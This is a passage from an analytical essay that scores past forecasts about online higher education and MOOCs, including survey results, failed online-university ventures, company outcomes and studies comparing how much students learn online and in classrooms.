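The second survey ran from 28 August to 31 October 2011 and drew 1,021 respondents. According to Elon University's *The 2012 Survey*, they had to choose between two descriptions of higher education in 2020. In one, most universities would still mostly require students to attend in person, with many traditional lectures and about the same graduation requirements. In the other, higher education would be "quite different". Of the respondents, 39% chose the first description, 60% chose the second, and 1% did not answer.

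The organisers described this result differently. Pew Research Center's *Bricks and clicks* opened by saying that a majority expected higher education to be quite different, while the introduction to Elon University's collection of signed answers called respondents "fairly evenly split". Pew's release also said that many experts expected rising costs to increase reliance on MOOCs. The release gave Coursera, MITx and Udacity as examples, but none of the three had launched when the survey closed. Respondents may well have had large free courses in mind, because Thrun's was already running, but the later fame of these three providers is not evidence of what respondents foresaw.

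The 60% scenario contained five claims that can be scored separately. Because the pandemic began during 2020, the table shows verdicts for both autumn 2019 and autumn 2020.

| Claim | Autumn 2019 | Autumn 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass adoption of teleconferencing and distance learning | No, if "mass" means most students: 37% took an online course | Yes: 74.1% took one |
| Many learning activities become individualised and "just-in-time" | Cannot be scored: no measure or threshold | Cannot be scored |
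| A transition to hybrid classes, with fewer meetings on campus | Unclear: federal data do not count hybrid classes | Probably, as an emergency measure |
| Most universities' assessment takes more account of individual outcomes | Cannot be scored: any small increase would do | Cannot be scored |
| Graduation requirements shift significantly to customised outcomes | No | No |

The verdict on the first claim depends on the definition of "mass", a problem that Jonathan Grudin, a researcher at Microsoft, raised in his answer. If a third of students is enough, the claim was already true in 2019. The hybrid claim is hard to check because federal statistics count students who mix online and campus courses, but do not count a single course that meets partly online and partly in a classroom as online study. The verdict on graduation requirements is the clearest. Colleges offered some flexible programmes,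 but a bachelor's degree still generally required a major and a set number of credits.

The 39% who expected little change were therefore closer to the truth in 2019, when most students still took no online course. By autumn 2020 each group was only partly right, because attendance had changed enormously, as the majority expected, but the rules for earning a degree had hardly changed.

### Why 60% agreement is not a 60% chance

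The share of people who choose an outcome doesn't show how likely they think it is. If all 1,021 respondents had given the changed university a 55% chance, all of them should have chosen it, and agreement would have been 100%. The result therefore shouldn't be scored as a forecast that gave the changed university a 60% chance. Scored that way, it would have a Brier score of 0.36 for 2019, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%.

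We can work out how little the 60% tells us. Suppose that one of the two scenarios had to come true and that everyone chose the one they thought more likely. The people who chose change then gave it a probability between 50% and 100%, and the others gave it between 0% and 50%. The lowest possible average is

(60 × 50% + 39 × 0%) / 99 = 30%

and the highest is

(60 × 100% + 39 × 50%) / 99 = 80%

So the respondents as a group might have thought the changed university quite unlikely or very likely.

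Even these limits are too narrow, because neither assumption holds. Many respondents expected something between the two scenarios, which the survey did not offer as a choice. Pew reported that many had picked the changed university as a "vote" for what they hoped would happen, while expecting something closer to the other scenario. Hugh Cline, who taught sociology and education at Columbia University, chose it but wrote that he "would be amazed if those changes occurred by 2020". Pamela Rutledge, a media psychologist, called her choice "more wishful than predictive". An anonymous respondent quoted by Elon University would have been much more comfortable choosing change if the date had been 2025 or 2030.

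About 613 people chose change and 398 chose little change. If at least 108 of the 613, fewer than one in five, wanted change but expected little of it, counting votes by expectation would erase the majority for change. Nobody counted how many people voted for what they wanted instead of what they expected, so we don't know which scenario most respondents expected.

The sample is a further problem. In 2004 Pew sent just under 1,000 invitations and asked recipients to pass them on. Since 1,286 people completed the survey, at least 286 must have been invited by someone else. In 2011 the organisers also recruited through Twitter, Facebook and Google+, and invited people from two conferences on education and technology. People who attend such conferences know the subject well but may be unusually hopeful about it. Both reports say the results apply only to the people who answered, and Pew's 2012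 release adds that "this is not a formal forecast".

If the same people judge many predictions, the share who agree with each one can still show whether the group can tell likely events from unlikely ones. In 2004, only 32% agreed that by 2014 most American votes would be cast online, with better security and higher turnout, so respondents were not agreeing with everything. But this test needs many outcomes, and several of the 14 predictions are too vague to score.

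### Scoring named respondents

The signed answers are often better forecasts than the scenarios, because respondents added their own dates and numbers. They are not a fair sample, since about half the respondents stayed anonymous and Elon published only some of the answers. A scorer can also confuse the scenarios, because Pew's release calls the changed university the first scenario, but respondents who wrote about the "second scenario" usually meant the changed university too.

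Three of those who expected large changes did poorly, in different ways:

- Bryan Alexander, of a nonprofit that promoted technology in liberal arts colleges, predicted that online learning would be the default by 2020 and that the number of campuses would dwindle. Online study was not the default in 2019. The number of colleges did fall, but almost entirely because for-profit colleges closed or left the federal count. He also expected a split between well-supported researchers and badly paid part-time teachers, which a scorer would have to check against staffing records.
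- Rick Holmgren, chief information officer at Allegheny College, imagined that many institutions, particularly large state ones, would award credentials for demonstrated competence, perhaps without any classes. Western Governors already worked largely in this way, but the large state universities did not follow it.
- John Smart, who taught emerging technologies, expected the number of young people taking online undergraduate degrees to double about every two years and reach 8–10% by 2020. Doubling at that pace for nine years means growing about 23-fold, so he must have thought the share was only about 0.4% in 2011. In fact 13.9% of all college students were fully online by 2014. That figure includes older and graduate students, who are more likely to study online, but it suggests that he badly underestimated how much online study already existed.

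The sceptics did better on the main question. Steve Jones, a communication professor at the University of Illinois-Chicago, wrote that "By 2020 not much will have changed". This was largely accurate until the pandemic moved many classes online in 2020. Mark Franklin, who ran computing services at Dartmouth College's engineering school, also correctly expected the existing format to last, but he was too pessimistic about the technology. He listed fast internet access on every campus among the signs of real change, which he thought might not appear until 2050. Campus wireless networks were common long before 2020.

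Daren Brabham, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina, made the least successful sceptical forecast. He predicted a "tremendous backlash" against distance education in the near future, because people would realise how poor it was. Instead, the share of students taking online courses kept rising. He was more accurate about for-profit colleges. He considered their courses especially bad, and their enrolment collapsed.

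One of the best forecasts came from Ed Kelly, a retired community college teacher. He predicted a "great shakeout" of for-profit colleges by 2020, with very few surviving. He exaggerated, since 683 were left in 2022–23, but that was less than half the number nine years earlier.

### How the Horizon panels worked

The New Media Consortium, which published the Horizon Reports until 2017, began in 1993. Its founders were hardware manufacturers, software developers and publishers who needed universities to accept their multimedia products. *A critical assessment of the NMC Horizon reports project* (Grussendorf, 2018) examined how the consortium made its forecasts and how people used them.

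Each panel used a modified Delphi method. In a Delphi exercise, experts give their judgements, see a summary of the group's views, and reconsider over several rounds until they reach a shared answer. The Horizon panels reviewed current research and practice, discussed candidate technologies on a public website, and narrowed them to six. They sorted the six by expected time to adoption: one year or less, two to three years, or four to five years. About a third of the panel was new each year.

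These forecasts have dates, unlike most predictions from the 1990s. But the three groups do not say how many colleges must use a technology, or how much, before it counts as adopted. The panels also gave no probabilities. Because the Delphi method encourages panelists to converge, their agreement is no better a substitute for a probability than the 60% in the 2011 survey.

A technology forecast to be four to five years away in 2014 should be two to three years away in the 2016 forecast. But the school editions put wearable devices, such as smart watches, four to five years away in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Learning analytics, which uses data about each student to adapt teaching, appeared in five of the seven school editions from 2011 to 2017 but never in the one-year group. Either the earlier forecasts were too optimistic or the panels had changed their minds. Each new edition replaced the old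 date without scoring it.

### Counting papers instead of classrooms

In 2011, Martin and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to check the reports. They grouped the technologies in the forecasts from 2004 to 2010 into broader trends, then counted publications about each trend in Google Scholar to see whether interest rose when the panels had predicted. They found that the social web and mobile devices had the most influence, and they expected games to matter more after 2010. According to Grussendorf, they concluded that the forecasts were well suited to analysing broad trends.

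Other researchers later applied the same method to the school editions from 2011 to 2017. These contained 42 predictions, of which 30 fell into six themes, such as mobile devices, games and artificial intelligence. The researchers counted papers with the relevant words in their titles and repeated each search three times, on different days and computers. They also adjusted for the growth of the field:

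Adjusted count = papers on the technology × (average education papers per year / education papers that year)

If a year had 20% more education papers than average, for example, that year's count was divided by 1.2. This prevents general growth in publishing from making every prediction look correct.

The adjustment doesn't solve the larger problem that the number of papers about a technology doesn't show how widely it is used in classrooms. Researchers write about what is new, so they may publish many papers on a promising device that no college buys and few on a tool that everyone uses. Martin's team had first tried to compare the forecasts with sales of the technologies, which would have been a closer measure of adoption, but gave up because education was too small a part of the market to affect the totals.

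The Horizon Reports may also have led to some of the papers. Grussendorf found that most of about 40 articles citing the reports in the British Journal of Educational Technology cited them as neutral evidence. Two used the 2011 report to explain why gesture-based computing, such as Microsoft's Kinect, was promising for education. In a count of publications, articles like these would count as evidence for the prediction they cite, even if colleges never used the technology for teaching.

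The forecasts could influence purchases in the same way. Grussendorf surveyed learning technologists and heads of university technology departments, almost all in the United Kingdom, and 64 answered most of the questions. Thirty said the reports influenced their decisions about which technologies to adopt, but only 16 gave predictive accuracy as a reason for reading them. The respondents were a small group of volunteers, so the exact numbers matter little. If a forecast comes true because colleges bought what the panel predicted, it is weak evidence that the panel was good at forecasting.

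The technology writer Audrey Watters complained in 2015 that the project did not revisit its earlier predictions or explain why trends appeared, vanished and came back. The consortium closed in December 2017, and EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, took over the reports. The 2019 report included a section called "Fail or Scale", which looked back at a few earlier predictions. Reviewing a few chosen cases can help explain why particular technologies spread or stalled, but it cannot show what share of all the predictions came true.

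A stronger test would use the panels' public discussions, which should show many of the technologies they considered and rejected. For each year, a scorer could compare how many colleges were using the chosen and rejected technologies five years later. If the rejected ones had spread just as widely, the panels' choices would have been no better than random picks from the list.

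## Scoring the targets of online universities and MOOC companies

Unlike the Horizon panels, promoters of online universities usually gave numbers. They had to tell ministers, university councils or investors how many students would enrol and by when, so their business plans contain some of the most precise forecasts of the period. Governments and universities relied on these numbers when they spent tens of millions, so it is reasonable to check how close they came. A target is not quite the same as a forecast, though, because a manager may set one high to motivate staff, and a founder who needs money has a reason to choose the figure that will raise it.

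### The UK e-University

In February 2000 David Blunkett, the British education secretary, proposed a national venture to sell online degrees around the world. British universities would supply the courses and award the degrees, and a new company, UK eUniversities Worldwide (UKeU), would provide the software and marketing. UKeU's first business plans projected 110,000 students within six years and 250,000 within ten, according to *£50m internet university a 'disgraceful waste'*, The Independent's article on the House of Commons education committee's 2005 report on the venture.

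A comparison with the University of Phoenix would have cast doubt on these figures. Phoenix had offered online degrees since 1989 and was the one clear financial success in the field. *A high-risk gamble on highbrow consumers* (Phillips, 2001) reported that it had 32,000 online students in December 2001. UKeU expected more than three times as many in half the time.

UKeU's first target was 5,600 students. By November 2003 it had about 900, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *The Real Story Behind the Failure of U.K. eUniversity* (2004). The exact number was 898, and *UKeU Overview* (Bacsich, 2005) shows that even this overstates demand for what the company had built. More than 400 of the places were on courses UKeU had adopted from universities, and another 200 or more were on a leadership course for professionals, all run on other software. Fewer than 300 were on the company's own learning platform,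 which cost £14.5 million to develop. The funding council for English universities withdrew its support in February 2004, and UKeU closed that summer.

The Commons committee put the cost at £44,000 per student, more than the cost of going to Oxford or Cambridge. The figure depends on which spending is counted. The funding council listed £49.5 million of spending, of which £7 million went on research, advisers and a teacher-training programme with China. In an answer recorded in Hansard (2005), a minister put spending on the company itself at £42.5 million and expected about £12.8 million of that to keep some value, mainly in course materials.

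| Spending included | Total | Per student |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, with research and the China programme | £49.5 million | £55,000 |
| The company only | £42.5 million | £47,000 |
| The company, less the value expected to remain | £29.7 million | £33,000 |

Much of this money would have been spent however many students enrolled. With 5,600 students, the company's £42.5 million would have come to about £7,600 each. The high cost per student is therefore largely a result of the enrolment shortfall, and a scorer shouldn't count it as a second failed forecast.

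People who studied the collapse disagreed about its causes. The committee concluded that the planners had been caught up in the dot-com boom, done virtually no market research, and insisted on teaching wholly online when students preferred a mix of online study and classes. Paul Bacsich, who advised the project from 2000 and later worked for the company, thought the committee had interviewed too few of the staff. *Lessons to be learned from the failure of UKeU* (Bacsich, 2010) calls the dot-com crash and weak marketing "comforting but erroneous" explanations. It puts more weight on the skills of the chief executive and board, poor trust between the company and its universities, and software development that took too much of the managers' attention.

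Bacsich is right that UKeU did some market research, but most of it came late. The two studies he describes as particularly influential date from January and April 2003, and the first course opened in March 2003. The board heard about earlier research in March 2002, after the company had signed its software agreement with Sun Microsystems. In April 2002, staff told the board that wholly online study was "not established" among corporate customers and faced competition from classroom teaching. They still reported a positive response from companies, based on questionnaires, visits and focus groups that did not commit the companies to buying anything.

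Richard Garrett, an analyst of international higher education, thought the funding council had been impatient. He argued in EDUCAUSE Review that 900 students was a respectable total for a handful of programmes in their first year, and that UKeU would probably have covered its costs in about five more years. Nobody can test that forecast, but UKeU had set its own target of 5,600 students and reached 16% of it.

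### Universitas 21 Global

Universitas 21, a consortium of research universities, made an even larger forecast. In 2001, 16 of its members and the publisher Thomson Learning set up U21Global, an online graduate school based in Singapore. The business plan, drawn up in 2000, forecast revenue of $820 million and an operating profit of $325 million in 2011, according to *Finances of e-school are not making the grade* (Newman, 2009). It also forecast enrolment of 27,000 by 2005 and potentially 500,000 by 2011, according to a press report quoted in *Another Cautionary Tale About Online Education Ventures* (Soltan, 2009).

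By the time the school opened in 2003, its managers had lowered their expectations. Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, relayed an announcement that the managers expected 800 students in the first intake and about 5,000 by 2004. The first MBA class had 500 students, according to Pollock (2003) in the education news digest *July/August 2003*.

| Target | Students enrolled | Share of target |
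|---|---|---|
| 800 in the first intake, 2003 | 500 | 63% |
| 5,000 by 2004 | About 600 in mid-2005 | 12% |
| 27,000 by 2005 | About 600 in mid-2005 | 2% |
| 500,000 by 2011 | 5,000 to 7,000 in 2009 | About 1% |

Longer-range forecasts had larger errors. A forecast for the next few months missed by a third, and the eleven-year forecast was on track to miss by 99%. The revised target for 2004 was also far too high, although the managers set it after the dot-com crash, when their first students were about to register.

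For 2009, Inside Higher Ed gave a count of 5,000, quoted in Krause's *Another one bites the dust* (2009), while the school's chief executive told Newman it was just under 7,000. A year later Business Standard reported 9,000 enrolments, but that was the total since the school opened. Comparing this running total with a target for current students would make the school look more successful than it was, though here the difference hardly matters.

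The financial forecast was for annual revenue of $820 million from 500,000 students, or about $1,640 each, whereas the MBA cost between $12,500 and $30,000. The planners must have been counting on a great many students in cheaper courses, but the school never carried out its plans to teach undergraduates.

Four British universities put more than £5.5 million into U21Global and had received about £40,000 by 2009. They told Newman that profit had not been their main aim and that they had gained expertise in online teaching. The University of Auckland, which left in 2008, also said it had learned from the experience. These benefits may have been real, but investors had been promised their money back in six to nine years under the plan.

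### Fathom

Columbia University's venture, Fathom, was aimed at people who wanted to learn but not necessarily to earn a degree. It opened its website in 2000 and sold short seminars and longer courses from a group that grew to 14 universities, museums and libraries. Phillips reported that Columbia was putting in $28 million. Ann Kirschner, Fathom's chief executive, told him that up to a quarter of continuing education students would learn online within ten years, and that Fathom was keeping a place in the market while it matured.

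The accounts show how hard it was to make money this way. In 2001 Fathom received $14.9 million from Columbia and earned $0.7 million in fees and sales, according to the Columbia University Senate's *Interim Report* (2002). A seminar of three to five hours cost $30,000 to $50,000 to produce and sold for $50, so it needed 600 to 1,000 buyers to cover production alone. In late 2001 Fathom would not disclose how many students it had, but it said 90,000 people had signed up for free newsletters.

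Fathom closed in March 2003. The University of Chicago's *The History of Fathom* (2004) reports that over 65,000 visitors enrolled in courses and seminars, a total that includes free seminars. Even if each of them had bought a $50 seminar, Fathom would have taken in about $3.3 million. Publishers Weekly's *Columbia Scuttles Web Course Venture* (2003) noted that Fathom was the second big university venture of this kind to fail, after New York University's NYU Online in 2001.

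Kirschner's market forecast can't be scored exactly, because "up to a quarter" sets no minimum and federal statistics do not count continuing education students separately. Its direction was reasonable, since about a quarter of all American college students were taking an online course by autumn 2012. But Fathom had closed nine years earlier, so an investor who backed it because of Kirschner's forecast would have lost their money even though online study did grow.

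Columbia already had a successful online business. Its engineering school had run a distance programme since 1986, recording its ordinary classes for students who could not move to New York. These students met the same admission requirements and earned the same master's degrees as students on campus. The programme had a small staff and a tight budget, and the dean said it made a small, steady profit. The Senate committee concluded that online courses did best as an extension of classes a school was already teaching.

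### Zemsky and Massy's explanation

In 2004 Robert Zemsky of the University of Pennsylvania and William Massy, an emeritus professor at Stanford, published *Thwarted Innovation*, a study of why e-learning had fallen short. In a summary for The Chronicle of Higher Education, they wrote that promoters had wrongly believed that people would use the courses and tools they built, that young people would take naturally to learning on computers, and that the technology would force professors to teach differently.

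The evidence came from six institutions known for investing in e-learning, including Michigan State University and the University of Texas at Austin. The researchers tracked the opinions of technical staff and of professors, most of whom had been early users. Within a year, nearly one in four changed their minds about how satisfied students would be if e-learning replaced classroom teaching. When the researchers returned to three of the campuses to ask why, they got the impression that nobody had asked the students.

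Zemsky and Massy also described how an online course could be abandoned. Colleges paid professors extra to design courses on any subject they liked, and the results were often impressive but idiosyncratic. After two or three years the professor moved on, and no colleague wanted to teach from another person's design. Meanwhile, most professors used the new software to put their existing notes and slides on the web. The field lacked what Zemsky and Massy called a dominant design, a standard form that everyone knows how to use, such as the spreadsheet.

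This account explains much about campus experiments but is less reliable as a judgement of online study in general. Carol Twigg, who ran a centre for redesigning college courses, objected on a distance-education mailing list in 2005 that most of the study rested on Zemsky and Massy's views of what had happened, not on their research. Another reader suggested that dot-com investors had decided e-learning was a failure but public institutions had not. Zemsky and Massy had studied staff at six institutions where most students already lived near a classroom, and they inferred what students wanted partly from the software that sold best in campus bookshops. Working adults who could not attend in the daytime had different reasons to study online.

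Zemsky and Massy forecast that progress over the next decade would be slow, "probably best described as plodding". If they meant enrolment, they were wrong, because the number of online students in Allen and Seaman's surveys tripled between 2004 and 2012, growing about 15% a year. If they meant how professors teach, they may have been right, but checking that would require a measure of how much teaching changed.

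### Western Governors University

Western Governors University, the virtual university that a group of western states announced in 1996, seemed at first to be another failure. In its first weeks of enrolment in 1998, it received 75 applications and enrolled 10 students, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Few Applicants Line Up for New Online University*. The state of California had refused to join and was planning its own virtual university. A spokesman for California's governor said the other states had "spent $9.5 million on 10 students".

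Western Governors University (WGU) failed to meet its forecast that it would quickly enrol thousands of students, and ended up with dozens, Inside Higher Ed later recalled. But enrolment had grown from 225 to more than 3,100 by about 2005, and it reached 50,000 in 2014, fifteen years after the university admitted its first student, according to Spaces4Learning's *WGU Marks Key Enrollment Milestone* (2014). The federal NCES page *Western Governors University* now shows 210,208 students. WGU's *Outcomes That Endure* (2025) reports that the university awarded 59,358 degrees in the 2025 fiscal year.

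Someone scoring the venture in 1999 would have judged the forecast correctly, but writing off the institution would have been a mistake. That mistake would have been hard to avoid using enrolment figures alone, since about six years after their first students arrived, Western Governors had some 3,100 students and U21Global had between 5,000 and 7,000.

Western Governors and U21Global offered different things. Western Governors sells accredited American degrees, mostly to people with full-time jobs, whose average age is 33. It charges about $4,000 for six months, however much a student completes. A bachelor's degree takes two and a half years and costs about $20,000 on average, according to the university's own figures in Axios' *The online school helping Washington level up* (2025). U21Global charged up to $30,000, and one of its critics, the law professor Jane Kelsey, argued that its students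 had no guarantee other countries would recognise the qualification. Comparing two institutions can't show which of these differences mattered most.

Western Governors is also an exceptional case, since many other virtual universities of its time were only shared catalogues. Its growth doesn't mean that UKeU would also have become very large if given more time. Even Western Governors took about 25 years to reach 210,000 students, and UKeU had planned to have 250,000 students in ten years.

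### Thrun's two forecasts

In March 2012, Wired reported two forecasts by Sebastian Thrun, a founder of Udacity. He imagined that in ten years job applicants would tout their Udacity degrees. He also said that in fifty years only ten institutions in the world would be delivering higher education, and that Udacity had a chance of being one of them.

The first forecast was due to come true by 2022. On its ordinary meaning it was wrong, because Udacity had no degrees of its own for applicants to tout. Its main product was the "nanodegree", a certificate for a few months' study of a job skill such as programming or data analysis. It had also helped Georgia Tech build a cheap online master's degree in computer science, but Georgia Tech awarded the degree. If nanodegrees count as degrees, the forecast was true but almost uninformative, because some applicants certainly listed them and Thrun did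 not say how many would.

The second forecast runs to 2062, so it isn't yet false, but there is no sign of colleges closing at the rate it requires. The United States alone had about 3,800 degree-granting institutions in 2024–25. Even if every college in the rest of the world had closed, about 15% of the remaining American institutions would have to disappear every year for the number to fall to ten by 2062. Since 2013–14, the American total has fallen by about 2% a year, with nearly all of the decline among for-profit colleges.

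### A billion learners

Anant Agarwal, the first head of edX, said he wanted to educate a billion people. This was an aspiration more than a forecast, and people quoted it with and without a deadline. If we allow ten years, we can score it using figures for the end of 2021, when the course directory Class Central put edX at about 42 million registered learners, or 4% of a billion. All the large MOOC providers outside China together had about 220 million, and many people must have registered with more than one.

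Coursera's founders, Daphne Koller and Andrew Ng, described a future in which top universities would teach millions of students instead of thousands. Measured by registrations, they succeeded almost at once, and few forecasts in this field have done as well on the measure the forecasters chose. Coursera passed a million registrations within months of opening in 2012 and had more than 190 million registered learners by late 2025.

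Registrations are a poor measure of student numbers. A student at an ordinary college has applied, usually paid, and chosen courses that count towards a degree, whereas registering for a MOOC takes only an email address and a click. The count never goes down, because nobody has to withdraw, and one person who joins five courses may appear as five registrations. The University of Queensland's *UQx hits half a million enrolments* (2015) announced that the university's edX courses had attracted more than 500,000 registrations in eighteen months. The programme's director, John Zornig, added that such numbers "only tell a small part of the MOOC story".

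In *The MOOC Pivot*, published in Science in 2019, Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente of MIT analysed all the courses that Harvard and MIT had run on edX from 2012 to 2018. The courses drew 12.67 million registrations from 5.63 million people. About half of those who registered for a course never opened it. Nearly 6% of participants finished in 2014–15, but only about 3% did in 2017–18. At rates between 3% and 6%, the registrations would amount to about 400,000 to 750,000 completed courses in six years, which is a lot of teaching for two universities but falls short of educating millions of students.

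Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente found two other trends that counted against the early hopes. The share of learners who took another course the following year fell from 38% in the first cohort to 7% in the latest. Nearly all the growth in participation came from the world's richest countries, although many of the founders had expected the courses mainly to spread education to poor countries.

### Whether completion is the right measure

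Defenders of MOOCs, including Koller, Ng and their colleagues in 2013, replied that completion is the wrong test for a free course. Many people register to see what a course covers, to watch one lecture or to look up a method they need at work. This is a good argument, because people who never meant to finish lower the completion rate even when nothing has gone wrong.

Reich had tested the reply in an earlier study of nine Harvard courses, which asked people at the start what they intended to do. Of those who said they meant to complete the course, 22% earned a certificate, compared with 6% of those who meant to browse. Overall completion rates therefore exaggerate the failure. But nearly four in five of those who meant to finish did not, and people who answer a survey are probably keener than those who ignore it.

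Completion is similarly higher among learners who pay. In 2017–18, 46% of those who had paid for a verified certificate completed their course, about fifteen times the rate for all learners. Some of this gap arises because people pay when they already expect to finish, so it does not show that charging everyone would raise completion to 46%.

If most people on a platform are browsing, as this defence claims, they are using something more like a library or a television channel than a university. That may be well worth having, but the founders had said they would educate millions or a billion people, and investors and trustees had understood this to mean competition for colleges. A scorer who counts browsers as students when judging MOOCs by registrations can't fairly leave them out of other calculations.

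### The trial at San Jose State

San Jose State University, a public university in California, gave MOOC methods a harder test by using them in courses that counted towards a degree. In January 2013 it announced a trial with Udacity of three introductory courses, in remedial mathematics, college algebra and statistics. Each course took about a hundred students for credit, and they paid $150 per course, far less than the usual price. San Jose State professors designed the material with Udacity, which added online mentors, so these students had more help than people in an ordinary MOOC.

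In each of the three courses that spring, no more than 51% of the students passed, compared with at least 74% in the classroom versions. Remedial mathematics had the lowest pass rate, about a quarter. The university suspended the partnership in July.

The comparison is not a fair experiment, because nobody assigned students to the two versions at random. About half of those taking the Udacity courses were not San Jose State students, and many were still in high school. The university's own students in the remedial course had already failed it once. Some of the high school students had no reliable computer at home. A classroom course with the same students would probably have had a low pass rate too.

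The summer session's results support this explanation. Pass rates rose to 83% in statistics and about 73% in algebra, though they stayed near 30% in remedial mathematics. Udacity had made some improvements, such as giving students more warning about deadlines. But the students had also changed, because anyone could now enrol, and about half of those who did already had a college degree. It is impossible to say how much of the rise came from each change.

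Firmin and colleagues (2014) later analyzed the spring courses and found that the best predictor of passing was how much work students did, such as how many problem sets they handed in, rather than their background. Udacity and the governor of California had hoped that cheap online courses would help the students whom colleges served badly, but those students found it hardest to keep up without a class to attend.

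### What happened to the companies

Thrun had hoped that Udacity would be one of the world's last ten universities. In November 2013 he told Fast Company, "We have a lousy product," and he moved Udacity towards training for technology jobs. The company launched its nanodegrees the next year, with employers such as AT&T helping to design them. In 2024 the consulting firm Accenture bought Udacity to use in training its clients' staff.

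edX took a different route to a similar place. In 2021 Harvard and MIT sold it for $800 million to 2U, whose managers hoped that edX's tens of millions of registered learners would become a cheap source of applicants for the online degrees it ran with universities. It was a bet that registrations could be turned into students. In July 2024 2U filed for bankruptcy with more than $900 million of debt, some of which it had taken on to buy edX. Its lenders took control that September, and edX stayed open. The bankruptcy is evidence against the price 2U paid and the debt it carried, more than against online courses, which millions of people were still taking. Harvard and MIT did rather well out of the sale, and put the proceeds into a nonprofit for education.

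Coursera is the strongest example in the MOOC companies' favor. Its revenue rose from $184 million in 2019 to $695 million in 2024 and about $750 million in 2025. Most of this came from individuals paying for certificates and subscriptions and from employers buying training for their staff. Many of the popular certificates came from companies such as Google and IBM rather than universities, and prepared people for jobs such as technical support and data analysis. Coursera also hosted full degrees, which universities awarded and charged for, but these brought in less than a tenth of its revenue in 2024.

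The companies found a large market in short courses for people who already had jobs, and often degrees, and this market grew for more than a decade. Their attempt to replace the degree, which had alarmed university trustees in 2012, produced very little. When MOOC companies offered degrees, they did so on behalf of existing universities.

| Forecast or aim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Udacity degrees touted by job applicants by 2022 | Failed: Udacity offered short certificates |
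| Ten institutions left in the world by 2062 | Open, with no movement towards it |
| edX to educate a billion people | About 42 million registered by the end of 2021 |
| Coursera's university partners to teach millions | Met on registrations, doubtful on completed courses |

Even the market that grew has disappointed investors. Coursera was worth about $4.3 billion when it went public in March 2021, during the pandemic boom in online study. By 2024 it had not made an annual profit. In December 2025 it agreed to merge with Udemy, a marketplace where independent teachers sell practical courses, in a deal that valued the two companies together at about $2.5 billion.

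## Scoring claims that online courses would teach as well for less

Most forecasts of disruption assumed that students would learn as much online as in a classroom, and that teaching them online would cost far less. High MOOC registrations are not evidence for either assumption. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates made unusually specific claims about both quality and price at a technology conference in August 2010. Researchers have since measured what students learn online and what they pay.

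### What Gates predicted

Gates said that in five years people would be able to find "the best lectures in the world" for free on the Web, and that this would be "better than any single university". He thought that "only technology" could reduce the tuition for four years of college from $200,000 to $20,000 or even $2,000. So place-based activity in college, he said, would become "five times less important".

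The wording comes from The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Bill Gates Predicts Technology Will Make 'Place-Based' Colleges Less Important* (2010). The headline added "in 5 Years", but in his remarks Gates applied the five years only to the lectures. Chacksfield, in *Bill Gates*, applied the deadline more broadly, writing that the internet would become the dominant force in education within five years. Gates gave no date for the $2,000 education, which he introduced as something "we're trying to do". Luzer, replying in the Washington Monthly, thought Gates tended to confuse what he would like to happen with what obviously would happen.

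| Claim | A possible measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best lectures free online by August 2015 | Free lectures from more leading universities than any one could match | Met |
| A $200,000 education for $2,000 (no date) | Total tuition for an accredited bachelor's degree | Not met so far |
| Place "five times less important" (no date) | Share of students taking no online course falls to a fifth of its 2010 level, or about 14% | Not met so far: from about 69% to 45% in 2024 |

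Gates's claim about lectures came true, but it was easy to get right. Academic Earth, a website launched in March 2009, already collected free lectures from Harvard, MIT, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, so a forecast of no change would have been nearly right. If he also meant that the web would give a better education than any university, he was wrong, since few people finished the free courses that followed.

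Gates's claim about price is still far from coming true. A bachelor's degree from Western Governors costs about $20,000 on average, ten times the $2,000 he predicted, and the university was charging similar prices in 2010. Even the fall from $200,000 to $20,000 is overstated, because $200,000 was the list price of an expensive private college, and most students at such colleges pay less.

### How to measure whether students learn as much

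A fair test compares similar students who take the same course and the same exam, some online and some in person. Researchers usually report the result as an effect size, which is the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. An effect of −0.2 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile.

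The forecasters never said how close online and classroom scores had to be to count as equal. A margin of 0.1 standard deviations is reasonable because a difference of that size moves an average student by only about four percentile places. Readers who prefer a margin of 0.05 or 0.2 can apply it to the same results.

### The Department of Education's meta-analysis

The most widely quoted evidence in favour of online teaching was a US Department of Education report, *Evaluation of Evidence-Based Practices in Online Learning* (Means, Toyama and colleagues, 2010). It combined 50 comparisons of online and classroom learning from research published between 1996 and July 2008. On average, the online students did better by 0.20 standard deviations.

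That average combined two kinds of course. In 23 of the comparisons, the "online" students took blended courses, which mix online work with classroom teaching, and did better by 0.35. In the other 27, they studied entirely online and did better by only 0.05, which could easily be chance.

Even the result for blended courses does not show that the technology helped, because the blended groups often had extra study time and materials. Across all 50 comparisons, the advantage was 0.40 where the curriculum and teaching methods differed between the groups, and 0.13 where they were nearly identical. Many of the studies were small, and the researchers had often taught the courses themselves. Medicine and health care were the most common subjects, and at least 19 of the comparisons lasted less than a month, so the results are a poor guide to a full degree.

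Figlio, Rush and Yin (2010), in *Is it Live or is it Internet?*, examined an earlier version of this evidence and made a stronger objection, that none of the studies had randomly assigned students to live or online versions of a full-term course with the same instructor and materials. The closest study compared one 45-minute lecture with one 45-minute session on a computer.

### Randomised trials of recorded lectures and blended courses

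Figlio and colleagues ran the experiment they thought was missing, in an introductory microeconomics course at a selective state university. In spring 2007 they offered volunteers a grade increase of half a letter to be randomly assigned to live or recorded lectures. Of the 312 students they analysed, 97 could attend the lectures in person and 215 could only watch recordings. Everyone had the same website, teaching assistants and exams.

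The live group averaged 79.9 out of 100 and the online group 78.5. The gap is equivalent to an effect size of about −0.15 for online study, but it was not statistically significant. It was 4.1 points among students with below-median grades and 11.3 among Hispanic students, though the second figure is very unreliable because the live group included only about eight Hispanic students.

Only 32% of students in the live group attended at least 90% of the lectures, and 36% attended fewer than 20%. Some probably watched the recordings through a friend's account. The trial therefore measured the effect of having access to live lectures, which may be smaller than the effect of attending them.

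*A Randomized Assessment of Online Learning* (Alpert, Couch and Harmon, 2016) compared classroom, blended and purely online versions of another microeconomics course. Students in the online version scored 5 to 10 points lower on the final exam than those in the classroom. Students in the blended version, who had less contact with the instructor, did not score significantly differently from those in the classroom.

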